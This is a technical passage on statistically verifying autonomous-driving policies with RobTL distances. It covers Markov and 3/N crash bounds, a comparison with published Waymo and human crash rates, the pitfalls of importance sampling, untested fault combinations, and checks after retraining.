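With a graded penalty such as ρ_gap, a small distance can hide a few severe crashes, but Markov's inequality limits how many. Let X be the increase in the penalty within a sorted pair of runs, counting decreases as 0. The average of X is the distance, so if the distance is at most η, then for any t above 0

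P(X ≥ t) ≤ η/t

The reason is that if a share s of the pairs have an increase of at least t, these pairs alone contribute at least s·t to the average. For η = 0.02, the limits are:

| Lost gap, up to the desired 40 m | Increase in penalty | Largest possible share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| at least 4 m | 0.1 | 20% |
| at least 10 m | 0.25 | 8% |
| at least 20 m | 0.5 | 4% |
| 40 m | 1 | 2% |

Suppose every nominal run has a gap of at least 30 metres at a given step, so that no nominal penalty exceeds 0.25. A perturbed run that has crashed has a gap of 0 and a penalty of 1, which is at least 0.75 more than the penalty of the nominal run it is paired with. At most 0.02/0.75, or about 2.7%, of perturbed runs can therefore have crashed by that step.

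This limit cannot be tightened without more information. If 266 of 10,000 perturbed runs crash and all other runs, nominal and perturbed, keep a gap of exactly 30 metres, the distance is 0.01995 and the formula is true. If 1% of nominal runs had gaps below 30 metres, the limit on crashes would rise to about 3.7%, because those runs could be paired with additional crashed runs.

The crash penalty avoids the problem. However, its threshold would have to be far below 0.02 to be useful for road safety, and confirming a threshold that low takes many more runs.

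### Rare crashes and the 3/N bound

Suppose N independent runs contain no crash. If the true crash probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. The bound is 3% for N = 100 and 0.3% for N = 1,000. The slightly higher figures given earlier for runs without crashes, such as 0.37% for 1,000 runs, come from two-sided intervals, which allow only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

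If no perturbed run crashes, the same bound applies to the RobTL distance for the crash penalty, because the increase in crash probability cannot exceed the crash probability under perturbation. N counts only independent runs of the driver, not extra copies of a run or samples from a stated distribution.

These bounds are weak compared with published crash rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in four US cities. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, the taxis had 64 crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own figures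 for crashes with any reported injury cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

To compare these rates with simulated runs, suppose the ego car drives at 25 metres per second. A run of 40 seconds then covers 1 kilometre, or about 0.62 miles:

| Evidence | Crashes per million miles | Crashes per million runs of 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs without a crash | up to 48,000 | up to 30,000 |
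| 1,000 runs without a crash | up to 4,800 | up to 3,000 |
| Human drivers, police-reportable crashes | 4.06 | 2.5 |
| Waymo, police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 0.8 |
| Human drivers, crashes with any injury | 3.77 | 2.3 |
| Waymo, crashes with any injury | 0.67 | 0.4 |

The bound from 1,000 runs is about 1,200 times the human rate of police-reportable crashes and almost 3,800 times Waymo's. Lowering it to the human rate would take about 1.2 million runs without a crash, or 13,000 hours of simulated driving. Lowering it to Waymo's rate would take 3.8 million runs without a crash. A single crash would raise the required number of runs by more than half.

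Crashes with a serious injury or death are rarer still, at 0.21 per million miles for human drivers by Waymo's estimate. Ruling out a higher rate for the agent would take about 23 million runs without such a crash, in a simulator that also modelled injuries.

This comparison is rough. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, so they are not targets for a highway driver. A simulated crash flag also counts every contact, however light, while IIHS judged only 22% of 736 reported crashes from several companies serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police. But even if Waymo's cars made contact five times as often as they had police-reportable crashes, the bound from 1,000 runs would still be about 750 times higher than their contact rate.

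Real crash rates vary with conditions, as simulated ones do. IIHS found Waymo's crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let p(ω) be the probability of a run's random events ω in ordinary traffic, and q(ω) their probability in the altered traffic. If Xᵢ is 1 when run i crashes and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash probability in ordinary traffic is

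(1/N) · Σ Xᵢ · p(ωᵢ)/q(ωᵢ)

This estimate is correct on average, provided every crash that can happen in ordinary traffic can also happen in the altered traffic.

Suppose the car ahead makes an emergency stop in one run out of 100,000, and the ego car crashes in a tenth of those runs. The true rate is then one crash per million runs. A user simulates 1,000 runs with the probability of an emergency stop raised to 0.5. The ego car crashes in about 50 of them. Each crash gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is 50 · 0.00002/1,000, or one per million. Its standard error is about 0.14 per million. Ordinary sampling would need about 53 million runs to be as precise.

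The method can fail badly if the user overlooks a cause of crashes. Suppose that other cars cutting in also cause ten crashes per million runs, making the true rate 11 per million. The altered traffic makes emergency stops common but leaves cut-in crashes rare. In about 99.5% of such studies, none of the roughly 500 runs without an emergency stop would crash. The estimate would then be about one per million, with a small standard error and no sign that the true rate was 11 times higher. In the remaining studies, a single crash with a weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to around 2,000 per million.

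A careful user would therefore report the two parts separately. The 500 or so runs without an emergency stop give an upper bound no tighter than about 0.6% on the probability of other crashes.

The weights also require the user to know and control the simulator's random choices. For graded penalties, the distance can use weighted shares of runs instead of ordinary ones. Castiglioni and colleagues do not use importance sampling, but they plan to study stratified sampling, which divides the possible random inputs into groups and draws a set number of runs from each. They note that an existing statistical model checker for PCTL needs considerably fewer runs with this method, but only for formulas of a particular form.

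RobTL already does something similar for rare faults, because a perturbation makes the fault occur in every perturbed run. If a brake fault occurs in a share f of ordinary runs, independently of the traffic, it raises the overall crash probability by f times the increase it causes when present. For example, a fault that occurs in one run out of 100,000 and raises the crash probability in that run by 0.05 adds 0.5 crashes per million runs. If the fault's frequency is known, the user can choose the threshold this way.

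### Perturbations nobody tested

A driver can pass two checks and fail when both faults occur together. Suppose the ego car approaches a stationary vehicle at 25 metres per second and brakes fully once the sensed gap falls to 66.5 metres:

| Condition | True gap when braking starts | Stopping distance | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 66.5 m | 62.5 m | 4.0 m |
| Sensor always reads 3 m too high | 63.5 m | 62.5 m | 1.0 m |
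| Brakes deliver 95% | 66.5 m | 65.8 m | 0.7 m |
| Both faults | 63.5 m | 65.8 m | none, crash at 4.7 m/s |

With the crash penalty, the distance is 0 for each fault alone and 1 for both together. The gap penalty gives some warning of the crash when each fault is tested alone. The nominal car's final gap of 4 metres has a penalty of 0.9, only 0.1 below the penalty for a crash. One fault alone reduces this margin by 0.075, and the other by 0.082.

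The number of checks needed to test all combinations grows quickly. The four highway disturbances described earlier require 15 checks at one size each, including checks of single disturbances, and 624 at four sizes each.

Untested values between two tested ones are a separate problem. Suppose the distance D(e) for a single sensor error of e metres is 0.010 at 1 metre and 0.012 at 4 metres. Without further assumptions, it could be anything at 2.5 metres. A Lipschitz condition is enough to close the gap. It requires a constant L such that

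|D(e) − D(e′)| ≤ L · |e − e′|

For two tested values w metres apart, the distance at any value between them is then at most (D₁ + D₂ + L·w)/2. With L = 0.005 per metre, this bound is 0.0185, so the threshold of 0.02 holds for every error from 1 to 4 metres. With L = 0.02, the bound is 0.041, which exceeds the threshold, and the user would have to test errors less than a metre apart.

Simulated runs cannot prove a value of L, but it can sometimes be proved from what is known about the policy. Suppose a memoryless policy changes its action at k sensed gaps, and the true gaps at the moment of the error are spread evenly over 20 metres. Two errors that differ by one metre then lead to different actions in at most k/20 of runs. If a different action changes the penalty by at most c, L = k·c/20 is large enough. For example, k = 1 and c = 0.1 give L = 0.005.

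This argument depends on varied traffic. If every run starts from the same data state, as in STARK's simulator, a tiny change in the error can alter the first action in every run, and D can jump. For a neural policy, k is also usually unknown. An engineer who wants a guarantee for a range of braking strengths can instead use a proof like that of Prebet and colleagues.

### After retraining

A verdict applies only to the set of weights that was checked. Prebet and colleagues trained their second network for up to 40,000 steps and kept the best version, which they reached after 22,000. A check of that version would not have covered the network at 21,000 or 40,000 steps.

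A RobTL verdict can carry over to a retrained policy, but the condition is strict. Let S and Sᵖ be the old policy's nominal and perturbed behaviour, and R and Rᵖ the new policy's. At each step,

W(R, Rᵖ) ≤ W(R, S) + W(S, Sᵖ) + W(Sᵖ, Rᵖ)

In the 2,500-run example, the upper limit on the middle term was 0.0186 and the threshold was 0.02, which left at most 0.0014 for the other two terms. Checking the new policy directly is usually easier, as with the similar bound for DisTL.

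The term W(R, S) measures how much better the new policy is in normal driving, so an improvement there can make the formula false. If retraining turned driver A from the earlier table into driver B, crashes would fall from 30% to 1% in normal driving and from 31% to 7% with the fault, but the RobTL verdict would change from "true" to "false".

Repeated retraining also increases the chance of a false pass. If a developer checks 20 policies that all violate the formula, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly returning "true", the probability that at least one policy passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reducing the permitted error of each check to 0.25% keeps that probability at or below 5%.

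### What the method offers

RobTL and DisTL checks treat the policy as a black box, so network size does not limit them, although it did limit the verification by Prebet and colleagues.

The distances behind a verdict also show when driving gets worse and by how much. Suppose two policies have the following gap distances after the same sensor error:

| Seconds after the error | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
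|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Policy Q | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

For both policies, the distance stays below 0.02 for ten seconds. Policy P loses more of its gap at first but recovers, while policy Q is still getting worse when the comparison ends. An engineer who plotted these distances, as Castiglioni and colleagues did for their engine, would extend the comparison for policy Q before trusting that policy. A crash rate for the whole run would reveal the difference only if it led to crashes.

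The same distance can compare two policies, P and Q, directly, which avoids the weakness of comparing each policy only with its own normal driving. If the distance from Q's perturbed behaviour to P's is 0 at some step, then P's penalty at that step is no higher than Q's at any quantile, so P is at least as good as Q in both its typical and its worst runs.
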